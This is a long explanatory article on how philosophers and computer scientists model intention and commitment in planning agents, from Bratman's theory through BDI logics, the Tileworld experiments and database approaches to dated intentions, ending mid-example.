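# How planning agents represent intentions, and how their commitments can be verified

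## What is an intention, and why would a planning agent need one?

An intention is a state of being settled on an action or a plan. Someone who intends to take the Sunday flight home has stopped asking whether to take it. She arranges the weekend around the flight, and on Sunday she sets off for the airport. Philosophers study intentions because so much of what people do follows from earlier decisions. Computer scientists became interested in the 1980s, when they wanted machines that could plan in a world that changes while the machine computes. An agent is committed to an intention when it keeps that intention until certain conditions for dropping it are met. People who depend on such an agent often want to verify its commitments, which means establishing from outside, by proof, test or inspection, that the agent has a commitment or will keep it.

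### Belief, desire and intention

The usual starting point is the philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he treated intentions as parts of larger, unfinished plans that let people organise their activities over time and coordinate with one another.

Several of his papers use the same example, in which he is in a hotel away from home and intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He has beliefs about the trip, such as that a cab will get him to the airport. His desires are to get home, see an old friend before he leaves, and avoid spending too much. But he could want to be home on Sunday, believe that the flight would get him there, and still be wondering whether to stay until Monday. He has the intention only once he has decided to leave on Sunday.

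Some philosophers have tried to reduce intention to a particular combination of belief and desire. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Bratman pointed to a difference between wanting and intending that this reduction has trouble explaining. He can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, even though he knows he cannot do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend to do both. People also choose between options that attract them equally, so the decision settles something their desires left open.

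An agent can pursue goals without intentions. Bratman grants in *Moore on Intention and Volition* (1994) that beliefs and desires may be enough to explain what a cat does. His claim that intentions are also needed is about agents that plan.

### Intending to act and acting intentionally

The word "intention" applies to both actions and states of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) opens with the example of an author who intends to finish an entry by the end of the month, types with the further intention of writing a sentence, and types intentionally.

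An older approach starts with the action and counts it as intentional if the agent's desires and beliefs explain it in the right way. For example, a man raises his arm because he wants a cab and believes that this is how to signal for one. The approach needs no separate state of intending to explain this. It handles the arm-raising well enough but works badly for the Sunday flight, because on Friday there is no action to explain and there may never be one. Donald Davidson, who had championed the approach, later stressed that a person can intend to do something and never do it. Bratman adds that the person might die in the meantime. He therefore starts with the intention for the future and asks what it does for the person who has it.

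People can also do something intentionally without having intended exactly that. Bratman imagines an ambidextrous player who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target with a missile in each. The games are hard and there is a reward for hitting either target, but the player knows that the machines will shut down before he can hit both. He tries for both anyway, since that improves his chances of hitting one, and through skill he hits target 1. He hit it intentionally, but if he also intended to hit it, he must have intended to hit target 2 as well, because he was trying just as hard there. He would then have intended two things that he knew he could not both do, which would be irrational, yet his strategy was sensible. Bratman concludes that the player intended something weaker, such as to try for each target.

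According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hugh McCann objected that Bratman ends up with too many states that all look like intentions. One could instead say that the player did intend both hits, and that a good enough reason can outweigh the demand for consistency. On either view, an onlooker who sees someone act on purpose can't tell from that alone what the person had settled on beforehand, because people can act on purpose without having settled on anything, as when someone catches a ball thrown without warning.

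### Why settle a question early?

*Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) gives two reasons to decide in advance, even though a planner may turn out to be wrong about the future. First, deliberation takes time, and there is often little of it at the moment of action. Second, deciding in advance makes coordination possible. In Bratman's example, his spouse can plan to meet him at the airport only if he has settled when he is coming, and he can fit in an old friend only if he knows when he is leaving.

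Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, start from decision theory, where an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility given its beliefs and desires. An agent with unlimited computing power could perhaps recalculate this at every instant. A real agent needs time to calculate, and the longer it takes, the more likely it is that something has changed and invalidated its assumptions. They propose letting the agent's earlier decisions reduce the work of later ones.

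In the proposed belief-desire-intention architecture, the agent has fairly direct representations of its beliefs, desires and intentions, with the intentions organised into plans. One component looks for means to the ends the agent already intends. Another responds to changes in the surroundings by proposing options that serve no existing plan. A filter checks every proposal against the existing plans. The agent then weighs the pros and cons of the compatible options, which is slow, and the option it chooses becomes a new intention. The filter normally blocks incompatible options, but a separate override mechanism can have one considered anyway if it meets certain conditions, such as signalling a serious threat.

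All this saves effort only if the filter takes much less computation than weighing the options. Bratman and colleagues therefore allow for a crude filter, such as one that rejects any option that overlaps in time with something the agent already intends. Such a filter might sometimes pass an incompatible option or block a compatible one. The override is harder to get right. An agent gains little from its plans if it reconsiders them at every surprise, but it will miss changes that matter if it hardly ever does. In their 1988 paper, they present this tension as a design problem and give no general setting that solves it.

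Plans can be incomplete. An agent may decide to pick up a book without yet deciding which route to take or which credit card to use, because details about the far future are often not worth working out.

### What an intention does

Back at the hotel, Bratman intends to fly on Sunday, so he has to work out how to get to the airport. His plan to see his friend in the afternoon rules out the afternoon limousine, so he does not need to compare its price or comfort with anything. He could take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost to choose between them. Suppose he settles on a cab at six. When he sees that it is six, he tries to get one, monitors whether he is succeeding, and tries for another if he misses the first.

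An intention has three roles: it makes the agent work out how to achieve it, rules out incompatible options, and leads the agent to track whether its attempts succeed and try again if they fail. In *Intention is choice with commitment*, the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque took these roles from Bratman and tried to capture them in formal definitions of when an agent may drop a goal. Bratman and colleagues give a slightly different list, with the influence of plans on belief in place of monitoring. For example, an agent who plans to attend a meeting can normally assume she will be there when reasoning about the rest of her day.

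These roles also help distinguish what someone intends from what he merely expects to bring about. A marathon runner knows that the race will wear down his sneakers, but, as Bratman observes, he does not look for ways to wear them down. A driver squeezing into a tight parking space may know that he will scratch the next car. If he intended the scratch, he would be disposed to check that he had made it, but Bratman points out that he need not be.

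### Consistency, coherence and stability

Intentions can serve this purpose only if they are consistent, meaning that the agent could carry out all of them together in a world where its beliefs are true. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch is inconsistent with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not necessarily with a plan just to buy the book, since the buyer might use a card.

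Means-end coherence requires an agent that intends an end to also intend the means it believes it must now adopt. The agent can put off choosing a means until it believes it must decide. For example, someone who intends to read a certain book today has to get it from the library or a shop. She can leave that choice open at breakfast, but shortly before both close, she can satisfy the requirement only by choosing one or by giving up her intention to read the book today.

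Stability is an intention's resistance to being reconsidered once it is formed. Bratman gives the example of a man who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can afford them. If he had learned that he could not get in, he would have had to reconsider, because nobody can rationally intend what he believes he cannot do. If he had only learned of another reason to see the play, he would have had nothing to reconsider. The higher price falls between these cases. Reconsidering might lead him to choose the concert, but it would take time and might upset other arrangements he has made around the play. If the time and disruption would outweigh the gain from switching, he does better to go in without reconsidering.

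So it can be reasonable to act on an intention even if one would reasonably have dropped it after thinking again. Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, which gives no general reason to keep to the plan if the view behind it proves wrong. Bratman thinks this leaves out the time and effort of reconsidering and the benefits of being reliable. He also doubts that people estimate that time and effort on each occasion. He thinks they rely on habits, which he judges by their long-run results. The one exception is that an agent should reconsider if dropping the plan would obviously be better, even after counting the effort of rethinking, and the agent has no special reason to distrust its own judgement.

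Philosophers disagree about where these norms get their authority. Bratman originally defended them on practical grounds, arguing that agents that respect them get more of what they rationally want in the long run. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics call the requirements of consistency and coherence a myth and hold that only the ordinary reasons for and against each action matter. A designer can leave that dispute open, since a program that constantly adopts clashing plans will get little done whichever side is right.

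### Promises and predictions

An intention is a commitment that an agent can have without anyone else knowing, whereas a social commitment is an obligation to another agent, created by a public act such as a promise. If Ann decides to have lunch at a certain café, she can change her mind without wronging anyone. If she has promised to meet Ben there, she owes it to him to come unless he releases her. Ann might also make the promise without intending to go, or intend to go without having told Ben. In practice, intentions and social commitments affect each other. Bratman notes that people are readier to make plans with someone who seldom reconsiders, which creates social pressure to be that sort of person.

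A firm belief is one held with high confidence. In discussions of intention, it is usually the belief that one will perform a certain action. For example, Ann may be 95 per cent sure that she will be at the café at noon, which means her credence, or degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.95. A description of her commitment would include other facts, above all what would make her drop the plan. However, philosophers disagree about whether a firm belief of the right kind might itself be an intention.

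### What Ben might want to know

Ben could ask whether Ann intends to come, whether she will keep that intention until noon, and whether she will arrive.

Suppose that at breakfast she does intend to come to lunch. At eleven a former colleague calls with a better offer, and she accepts it. If Ben had checked at breakfast, he would have been right about her intention but wrong to expect it to last. Now suppose that she turns the colleague down and sets out, but her train stops in a tunnel until two. She has kept the intention throughout and still misses lunch. Her arrival would not show whether she had the intention at breakfast or kept it, since she might have dropped the plan and gone into the café to get out of the rain.

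Ben needs different evidence for each answer. To know what Ann has settled on, he needs evidence about her current state of mind. To judge whether it will last, he needs to know how readily she reconsiders and what might tempt her to. To predict her arrival, he also needs to know about the trains.

Gregory Kavka devised a thought experiment in which a checker looks for an intention directly, and Bratman discusses a version of it by Edward McClennen. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon that would make them ill but not kill them. At midnight a machine tests for both the intention and the capacity to act on it, and the money arrives in the morning. By the afternoon there is no longer any reason to drink, because drinking cannot affect whether the money was paid. A rational person can foresee this. Even if she somehow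 formed the intention at midnight, an accurate machine would detect that she was not going to carry it out, and she would get nothing.

McClennen advises being the kind of person who sticks to such a plan, drinks the toxin and keeps the million. Bratman disagrees, because in the afternoon not drinking will obviously be better, and he thinks an intention need not be stable in such a case. He is less sure about artificial agents. A designer who cares only about long-run results could build in whichever policy for reconsidering intentions does best overall, and for some range of cases that might be McClennen's.

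## How do logics of agency define commitment to a goal?

A designer who wants an agent to keep its intentions has to state exactly when it may drop one. Cohen and Levesque gave a formal definition in 1990, intended as a specification for artificial agents, and much of the later work either repairs that definition or proposes an alternative. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, points out that the agents need not reason in this logic themselves; a designer uses it to describe them from outside.

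Cohen and Levesque set seven requirements for a theory of intention. Three are Bratman's roles for intention. Three more concern belief: an agent believes its intentions are possible, does not believe it will fail to carry them out, and in some circumstances believes it will succeed. The seventh is that an agent need not intend every side effect it expects.

### Worlds, beliefs and goals

The definition rests on possible-worlds semantics, a standard way of giving exact meanings to words such as "believes". Suppose Nora does not know whether it is raining in Paris. The logic represents her beliefs by a set of worlds, each a complete way things might be that is consistent with what she believes. It rains in Paris in some of these worlds and stays dry in others. She believes a statement if it is true in every world in the set. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, each world is a history, a single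 line of events that extends endlessly into the past and the future. A smaller set contains the histories she has chosen to aim for, and a statement is a goal of hers if it is true in all of those. She can choose only from the histories she believes possible, a constraint called realism.

Under these sets, Nora believes every logical truth and everything that follows from her beliefs, which no real person does. This defect is known as logical omniscience. Realism also turns everything she believes into a goal, because whatever she believes is true in every history she thinks possible, and so in every history she has chosen. If she believes that the sun will rise tomorrow, the sunrise is one of her goals. Cohen and Levesque need further conditions to pick out the goals she is actually working towards.

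### The persistent goal

An X-ray shows decay in one of Nora's teeth, and on Monday she decides to have it filled. Let p be the statement that she has had it filled. Creel sets out the definition of a persistent goal, here with Nora as the agent throughout:

P-GOAL(p) = GOAL(LATER p) ∧ BEL(¬p) ∧ BEFORE( BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p), ¬GOAL(LATER p) )

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not", □p means that p is true now and at all later times, and LATER p means that p is false now but true at some later time.

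GOAL(LATER p) requires that Nora gets the filling later in every history she has chosen. BEL(¬p) requires her to believe that she hasn't had it yet, since people don't set out to achieve what they think is already done. The BEFORE clause expresses her commitment by requiring that, if she ever stops having the goal, she must by then have come to believe either that p is true or that it never will be.

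Suppose the dentist fills the tooth on Thursday. Nora now believes p and can drop the goal. Because this depends on her belief rather than the state of her tooth, she could also drop the goal if the dentist had filled the neighbouring tooth and nobody had noticed. If the dentist instead finds a deep crack and pulls the tooth out, Nora then believes that nobody will ever fill it, so she can drop the goal in that case too.

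Other changes do not. If the dentist cancels, Nora can still get another appointment, so she has to keep the goal. She may postpone the filling to go to a concert, but she may not give it up for the concert, or because she is frightened. Confidence doesn't release her either. On Tuesday she may be sure that she will have the filling by Friday, but that is a belief that p will be true, and the definition requires a belief that p is true already. (An agent that dropped its goals as soon as it felt sure of them would never carry them out, a difficulty known as the Little Nell problem.)

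The BEFORE clause allows Nora to drop the goal only once she believes that p is true or that it never will be. Realism requires her to drop it in either case, because no history she then considers possible has p false now and true later. Her chosen histories are all among those she considers possible, so she can no longer have the goal.

The clause is also about the future, which matters for verifying commitments. At breakfast Ann intended to meet Ben for lunch, but at eleven she accepted a better offer. She dropped the goal although she believed lunch with Ben was neither achieved nor impossible, so on this definition she did not have a persistent goal at breakfast. Even an accurate inspection of her mind at breakfast could not have established this unless it also revealed how she would respond to the offer. Creel notes that agents may be wrong about their own commitments for the same reason,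 since they need not be aware that the BEFORE clause holds of them.

### Dropping a goal that has lost its point

The definition so far does not let Nora give up on the filling if it becomes pointless. Suppose a second X-ray shows that the dark patch was a flaw in the first picture. The dentist could still fill the tooth if Nora insisted, so the filling is neither done nor impossible, and she would have to keep pursuing it. Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, call the definition too strong for a similar reason, since an agent may sensibly abandon a goal once the higher goal behind it has been achieved some other way.

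Cohen and Levesque therefore also have a relativised form, which ties the goal to a further statement q, usually the reason for having it. The BEFORE clause becomes:

BEFORE( BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p) ∨ BEL(¬q), ¬GOAL(LATER p) )

If q is the statement that the tooth is decayed, Nora may drop the goal after the second X-ray, because she now believes q is false. She would have to drop it if the tooth were gone, but here she may keep it, since she could have some other reason for wanting a filling.

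The strength of a relativised commitment depends on q, which, as Herzig and Lorini observe, the theory leaves unspecified. If Nora keeps her goal for as long as she thinks the tooth is decayed, she is unlikely to give it up easily. If q is instead the statement that she has nothing nicer to do on Thursday, she can drop the goal when she gets a concert ticket. She still satisfies the definition, but her dentist can't safely rely on her commitment. An outsider therefore needs to know q to judge how committed she is.

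### Intending to do something

Cohen and Levesque define an intention to perform an action a as a persistent goal of a particular kind:

INTEND(a) = P-GOAL( DONE( BEL(HAPPENS a)? ; a ) )

The question mark turns a statement into a test that takes no time and succeeds only if the statement is true, and the semicolon means "followed by". So the agent has a persistent goal to have done the action *a* immediately after believing it was about to do *a*.

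The definition requires the agent to believe that the action is about to happen, so an agent cannot fulfil an intention by accident. Suppose Nora intends to telephone the dentist, and the phone in her pocket dials the number while she is running. She has made the call, but she did not believe beforehand that she was about to, so she has not yet done what she intended.

This belief is part of Nora's goal, so she doesn't need to have it on Monday. On Monday she only needs the goal of later believing that she is about to call, and then calling. Realism adds that she must think this possible. The definition alone doesn't require someone who intends to act next week to believe now that she will.

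Cohen and Levesque treat an intention to bring about a state of affairs, such as a filled tooth, a little differently. The agent has a persistent goal to bring the state about by some sequence of actions. Just before acting, it must believe that some course of action of its own will produce the result, though it need not know every detail. It must also not have the goal that the actions it actually performs fail to produce the result. Nora can therefore intend to have her tooth filled before she has worked out how to get to the surgery.

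### The filling and the pain

A logic has a side-effect problem if it implies that an agent intends everything it believes will accompany what it intends. Nora, for example, intends to get a filling and believes it will hurt, but she does not intend the pain, just as Bratman's marathon runner does not intend to wear down his sneakers. Cohen and Levesque's simple GOAL has this problem. The filling brings pain in every history Nora thinks possible, and her chosen histories are all among these. Since she gets the filling in all her chosen histories, she also feels pain in all of them, so the pain counts as a goal too.

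The persistent goal does better because it adds conditions that the pain doesn't meet. If Nora's tooth already hurts, she doesn't believe she is free of pain, so being in pain can't be one of her persistent goals. If she isn't in pain, she might hear on Wednesday that the dentist has a new anaesthetic. She then stops expecting pain, and it drops out of her chosen histories even though she hasn't suffered it and doesn't think it impossible. The BEFORE clause is therefore false of the pain, so the pain was never a persistent goal.

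The sources appear to disagree about an agent who never stops believing that fillings hurt. According to Creel, a persistent goal of p does not imply a persistent goal of its side effect, even if the agent always believes that p has that side effect. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) reply to Cohen and Levesque that the problem of commitment to side effects remains for such an agent in all but trivial cases.

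Creel is right that the step is not valid in general, and Rao and Georgeff are right about the ordinary patient who goes through with the filling. Suppose Nora expects pain all week and gets it on Thursday with the filling. Until then, pain lies ahead in all her chosen histories, and this changes only once she believes she has been hurt. Her case satisfies every condition, so on Monday she had a persistent goal of being hurt. Now suppose the dentist tells her on Wednesday that the tooth can no longer be filled, and she has not decided what to do instead. She drops the filling, and pain no longer lies ahead in all her chosen histories, although she believes neither that she has been hurt nor that she never will be. So she had no such goal on Monday. It is hard to accept that what the dentist tells Nora on Wednesday determines whether she was aiming at pain on Monday.

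The definition handles some other inferences better. An agent can have a persistent goal to have both tea and milk without having a persistent goal to have milk, because it may believe that there is already milk in the fridge. However, if two statements are logically equivalent, an agent with a persistent goal for one to be true also has a persistent goal for the other to be true, even if an ordinary person would never notice the equivalence.

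### Three objections from Singh

Munindar Singh published the best-known criticism of the theory in 1992, and Creel's thesis discusses it in detail. Singh first criticizes a theorem about persistent goals. Cohen and Levesque prove that p will eventually come true if an agent has a persistent goal of p, is never wrong when it believes p, and will not come to believe p impossible before it drops the goal.

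The proof assumes that no agent keeps a goal of this kind forever, so the agent eventually drops it. The BEFORE clause requires the agent to believe first either that p is true or that it never will be. The theorem already excludes the second belief, so the agent believes p, and since it is never wrong about that, p is true.

Singh's counterexample uses the goal that the German chancellor Helmut Kohl be on top of Mount Everest. If Singh had this as a persistent goal, never decided that it was impossible, and was never mistaken about whether Kohl was there, it would follow that Kohl will one day reach the summit, even if neither man does anything to bring this about. The problem comes from the assumption that every goal is eventually dropped. In reality, an idle agent could keep a hopeless goal forever, but the assumption excludes that history and leaves only those in which Kohl reaches the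 summit.

The next objection is that an agent in the model can't intend to repeat an action straight after intentionally performing it. An agent can have a persistent goal only of something it believes false, and at that point it believes that it has just performed the action. Creel imagines a farmer who plants alfalfa one season and wants to plant it again the next. If a step in the model is one season long, the farmer can't intend the second planting.

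Singh's remaining objection is that, under this definition, an agent cannot pursue two intentions at once unless it knows in advance how their steps will interleave. To satisfy an intention to perform a sequence of actions, the agent must believe at the start that exactly this sequence is about to happen. Someone cooking dinner and doing the laundry rarely knows whether she will stir the sauce before or after emptying the machine, so she could finish both jobs without satisfying her intentions.

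### Creel's amendments

According to Creel, the theory seemed worth repairing because researchers had already used it in an industrial robotics application and in a system for coordinating teams of agents. In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2007), which shares its title with the thesis, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger proposed that an agent intends an action for the sake of an outcome. A lumberjack who swings his axe twice wants the second cut to go deeper. Someone who rings an alarm again wants to warn the people within earshot now. The outcome of the second action is not yet true, so the agent can have it as a persistent goal. The farmer can likewise intend next season's harvest after this season's.

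They also distinguish weak intention from strong intention. An agent weakly intends a result if it has a persistent goal to bring it about by some action of its own, whether or not it has a plan. It strongly intends the result if it also believes that a particular course of action is about to produce it. The cook can weakly intend both the dinner and the laundry, and form strong intentions step by step as she sees what to do next. Strong intention requires the agent to actually hold this belief about the coming action, whereas Cohen and Levesque had placed the belief inside the goal. Since the BEFORE clause does not apply to this belief, the agent can change its plan without giving up its goal.

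Creel and colleagues deal with the case of Kohl on Everest by assuming that agents do not put things off for ever. An agent with a persistent goal must eventually form a strong intention to achieve it, unless it comes to think the goal impossible. Singh would then have to arrive at a plan that he believed would put Kohl on the summit, and the goal would come true only if he was right about the plan. But the theory still assumes that agents stop procrastinating, without explaining what makes them start. Strong intention also requires the agent to believe that its plan will certainly succeed. Nora knows that dental appointments sometimes go wrong, so she could sit down in the dentist's chair without strongly intending to have her tooth filled. Creel and colleagues acknowledge that logical omniscience and part of the side-effect problem remain.

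### Persistence without a special clause

Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin's *C&L Intention Revisited* (2004) rebuilds Cohen and Levesque's theory as a simpler propositional logic with a complete set of axioms and looks for the conditions under which goals persist. Herzig and Lorini develop this approach in their lectures, starting with what counts as a goal still to be achieved. For p to be such a goal, Cohen and Levesque require the agent to believe that p is false. But someone in bed who can't remember whether she locked the front door can surely make it her goal that the door be locked, even though she doesn't believe it is unlocked. Herzig and Lorini require only that the agent does not yet believe p and that she will come to believe it in all the histories she has chosen.

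The new wording also removes a logical oddity. The original allows an agent to have the goal that p be true and that it not believe p, for example that its friends are planning a party and it does not suspect this. The agent could never drop such a goal as achieved, because believing that the goal was achieved would require it to believe that its friends were planning a party.

Herzig and Lorini then derive persistence from an account of how events change the agent's mind. When an event happens, the agent keeps only those of its chosen histories in which the event happens now, and moves one step forward along them. So after any event its choices had not ruled out, the agent either believes p or still has the goal. This removes the need for a BEFORE clause or the unspecified q. The agent can lose the goal without believing p only after an event its choices had ruled out, as the second X-ray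 would be if Nora had excluded it.

The result assumes an idealised agent that notices every event and learns only that it has happened. It also does not specify what the agent should do after a surprise, and surprises matter most to someone like Ben, who wants to know whether Ann will come. However, it connects commitment to the events the agent has planned for, which an outsider could try to learn about in advance.

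Herzig and Lorini also find the original account of intending a result too strong, because it requires the agent to perform the final action itself, and Nora does not fill her own tooth. They find it too weak as well, because it does not require the agent's action to cause the result. Someone who wants sunshine and regularly eats breakfast just before sunrise could count as intending the sunshine. To fix this, they require the agent to believe that the rest of the world will not bring about the result on its own. Nobody can then intend the sunrise, since it is expected to happen whatever they do, but Nora can intend the filling because she knows that no dentist will fill her tooth unless she makes an appointment.

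### Intention in branching time

Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a primitive concept. Belief, goal and intention each have their own set of worlds, and separate axioms describe how intentions persist. Each world is a tree with one past and many possible futures, and its branches represent the agent's choices. Several trees represent uncertainty about the facts. If Nora does not know whether the surgery is open today, it is open in one tree and closed in another, and in each tree she can go or stay at home. Rao and Georgeff compare this to a decision tree, in which chance outcomes correspond to different worlds and decisions to branches within a world.

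Two new operators describe statements about the future, which are optional if true on at least one branch from the present and inevitable if true on all of them. Rao and Georgeff replace realism with strong realism: every world the agent believes possible must contain a smaller tree that is one of its goal worlds, and every goal world must contain a smaller tree that is one of its intention worlds. Nora, for example, drops branches as she moves from what she could do to what she wants, and then to what she intends.

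Strong realism solves the side-effect problem by allowing goal worlds that match nothing Nora believes possible. She may believe that fillings inevitably hurt and still have a goal world in which one doesn't. A goal must be true in all her goal worlds, so pain is not a goal, however long she keeps the belief. She can still use the belief in her planning, for example by taking a painkiller with her.

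The solution depends on Nora having a goal world that she believes could not be the real one, and Rao and Georgeff do not explain where such worlds come from. The logic allows her not to intend the pain, but it does not prevent her from intending it. Her intentions are also closed under their own implications, so if she intends the filling and intends that the filling bring pain, she intends the pain.

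### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Rao and Georgeff express commitment by axioms about how long an intention lasts. Let φ be the intended result and ◇ mean "now or at some later time". A U B means that A stays true until B becomes true, or for ever if B never does. For an agent that intends φ to come about eventually on every branch, the three axioms are:

Blind: INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U BEL(φ) )

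Single-minded: INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U ( BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) ) )

Open-minded: INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U ( BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) ) )

A blind agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent may also drop the intention if it no longer believes success is possible, and an open-minded agent may drop it if it is no longer one of the agent's goals.

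Suppose three patients intend to have a tooth filled, and each then learns that the X-ray was faulty and the tooth is sound. The open-minded patient no longer wants a filling, so she cancels. The single-minded patient keeps her appointment because she knows the dentist could still do it, and the blind patient keeps hers too. Then these two each lose the tooth in an accident. The single-minded patient sees that a filling is no longer an option and gives up the intention, but the blind patient has to keep it. Under Rao and Georgeff's other axioms, nobody can intend what they believe is no longer an option, so the blind patient can remain committed only by refusing to believe that the tooth is gone.

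The same axioms ensure that an agent that no longer believes an option is open to it no longer has that option as a goal. The open-minded patient may therefore drop her intention whenever the single-minded one may, and in other cases too. Rao and Georgeff match the open-minded agent to Cohen and Levesque's relativised persistent goal, and the single-minded agent to the basic form if its beliefs are assumed to be true. The open-minded axiom has the same weakness as the relativised form, in that it does not limit how often goals may change. A patient whose wishes changed every hour could still satisfy it.

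An agent can also mix these strategies. Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in agents that are open-minded about their ends but single-minded about their chosen means. Such a patient might decide against treatment altogether, but as long as she wants the filling, she will not start comparing dentists again.

Rao and Georgeff also assume that every intention is eventually dropped, and they derive a theorem similar to the one Singh attacked: a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded. The patient without a tooth, for example, will eventually believe that someone has filled it. They concede that the theorem is of limited use because it holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. They therefore add a version for a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions and keeps its beliefs about the goal while acting. This agent also comes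 to believe that it has succeeded, and it will have succeeded if its beliefs are true. The assumption that it keeps its beliefs about the goal is reasonable in a world without surprises, but the bicycle accident would violate it.

### How firm should a commitment be?

Rao and Georgeff classify these strategies without saying which is best. In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) described a system for studying such questions experimentally. It consists of a simulated robot in a simulated world that changes unpredictably, and the experimenter can adjust both. In the original game, the robot moves around a grid and scores by pushing tiles into holes that appear and disappear. Pollack and Ringuette expected that the best way to decide when to deliberate would depend heavily on the environment.

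In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to measure the effect of commitment. They removed the tiles, so the agent scored by reaching a hole before it vanished. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how long the agent spent planning, and how much of a plan it carried out before reconsidering, from bold agents that finished the current plan to cautious agents that reconsidered at every opportunity. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score available from the holes that had appeared.

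Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time on replanning that rarely altered what they did. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents could do better, since they noticed when a hole had disappeared or a better one had opened nearby. Planning time affected how quickly the world had to change before cautious agents overtook bold ones. If planning is very fast, an agent loses little by reconsidering often, but if it is slow, the world changes while the cautious agent is still planning. Performance also depended on how much the agent could observe and how reliably its actions worked.

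Boldness differs from blind commitment. Rao and Georgeff's axioms state which beliefs or goals release an agent from a commitment, whereas Kinny and Georgeff varied how often an agent reconsidered its plan. A single-minded agent may drop a goal that it no longer believes possible, but if it never reconsiders while carrying out its plan, it will not discover that the goal has become impossible, and an observer would have trouble telling it from a blindly committed agent. Predicting what an agent will do therefore requires knowing both what would release it and how soon it would notice.

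The Tileworld's developers later replicated and extended these experiments in an enhanced version of the system. They found that the value of filtering out options that conflict with existing plans depends considerably on the environment. This supports Pollack and Ringuette's expectation, at least within one family of simulated games. It doesn't establish how strictly agents should filter elsewhere, where tasks may not have a known score and a steady rate of change.

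Other researchers defined optimal reconsideration as deliberating exactly when deliberation would change the agent's intentions. No agent can follow this rule directly, because it would have to deliberate to find out whether deliberating would change anything. It can instead rely on an easily detected sign that a change is likely, such as the disappearance of its target. Later work on belief-desire-intention agents criticised designs that fix the level of commitment in advance, because a bold agent, which rarely reconsiders its intentions, may do well when its environment changes slowly but poorly when it changes quickly.

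Laboratory results may understate the value of persistence in people, too. *The Adaptive Value of Stubborn Goals* reports that people who stick to a goal too long usually do worse in laboratory tasks, and that models of decision making often treat this tendency as just a bias. Outside the laboratory, persistence can help because people have limited resources, make choices with long-term consequences and deal with other people.

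Philosophers also disagree about how much persistence rationality requires. According to *In defense of a strong persistence requirement on intention*, Sergio Tenenbaum thinks that it requires none, while Bratman holds that it is irrational to abandon an intention except for an alternative that one's reasons support better. John Broome, Luca Ferrero and Sarah Paul defend intermediate requirements. Even Bratman's requirement, which the paper calls strong, is in one respect weaker than Cohen and Levesque's basic definition, because it allows Ann to give up her intention to have lunch with Ben if her reasons really favour the colleague's offer.

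## How does a planner keep dated commitments consistent with its beliefs?

The Little Nell problem comes from a 1982 paper on planning by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. Nell lies tied to a railway track as a train approaches, and a program called Dudley works out that the train will crush her unless it removes her. Dudley plans to rescue her and adds to its model of the world that it will carry out this plan. In that model, Nell is now safe, so a consistency checker that deletes unnecessary plans deletes the rescue plan. Without the plan she is in danger again, and Dudley starts over.

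Dudley reasonably believes that Nell will be crushed unless it acts, which is its reason for having a plan. It also reasonably believes that she will be safe, which is true only if it carries out the plan. Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, argue that a planner has to keep these two kinds of belief separate. Dudley needs the second belief, because if it intends to free Nell at three o'clock, it may want to plan on walking her home at four. But since that belief depends on the plan, it must not cancel Dudley's reason for having the plan.

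### A planner and two databases

Their solution builds on Yoav Shoham's 2009 proposal in *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective*. Shoham separates a planner from two databases, one for beliefs and one for intentions. He treats the planner, which does the practical reasoning, as a black box. When the planner decides on an action, it enters a pair (a, t) in the intention database, meaning that the agent is to perform action a at time t. When it observes something, it enters a dated fact in the belief database. Each database must be consistent, both internally and with the other, so a new belief may force the agent to give up an intention. Shoham later developed these ideas into Timeful, a calendar app that Google bought in 2015.

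*AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective (Preliminary Version)* (van Zee and Doder, 2016) lists Shoham's three conditions for keeping an agent's intentions consistent with its beliefs. If one intended action immediately follows another, the earlier one must not have a result that rules out the later one. An agent that intends an action can't believe that the action's preconditions don't hold, and it must believe that the action's results will hold.

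Commitments need dates because many are useless if the agent fulfils them at the wrong time. Van Zee and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot called Bobby, whose manufacturer keeps updating its software. The original Bobby abandons a trip to buy beer when someone tells it to clean the house, then stops cleaning when a guest asks it to clear snow off a car. The next version no longer drops tasks but leaves each one until the last moment, so when an open bridge delays it, it reaches the grocery shop minutes after closing time. The last version schedules its tasks but can't reschedule them. When someone tells it at noon to clean the house, which takes three hours, it misses the two o'clock shopping trip needed for dinner.

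### Beliefs that depend on intentions

In the logic that van Zee and colleagues propose, time runs in numbered steps, and the agent performs exactly one action at each step (doing nothing counts as an action). The possible futures form a tree, as in Rao and Georgeff's logic, but the formulas include explicit dates. For example, do(food)₀ means Bobby buys food at time 0, and post(food)₁ means the result of buying food holds at time 1. The symbol □₀ before a statement means the statement is true on every path through the tree from time 0, and ◇₀ means it is true on at least one.

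In their main example, Bobby could buy food at time 0 or cleaning equipment at time 1, but it can't afford both:
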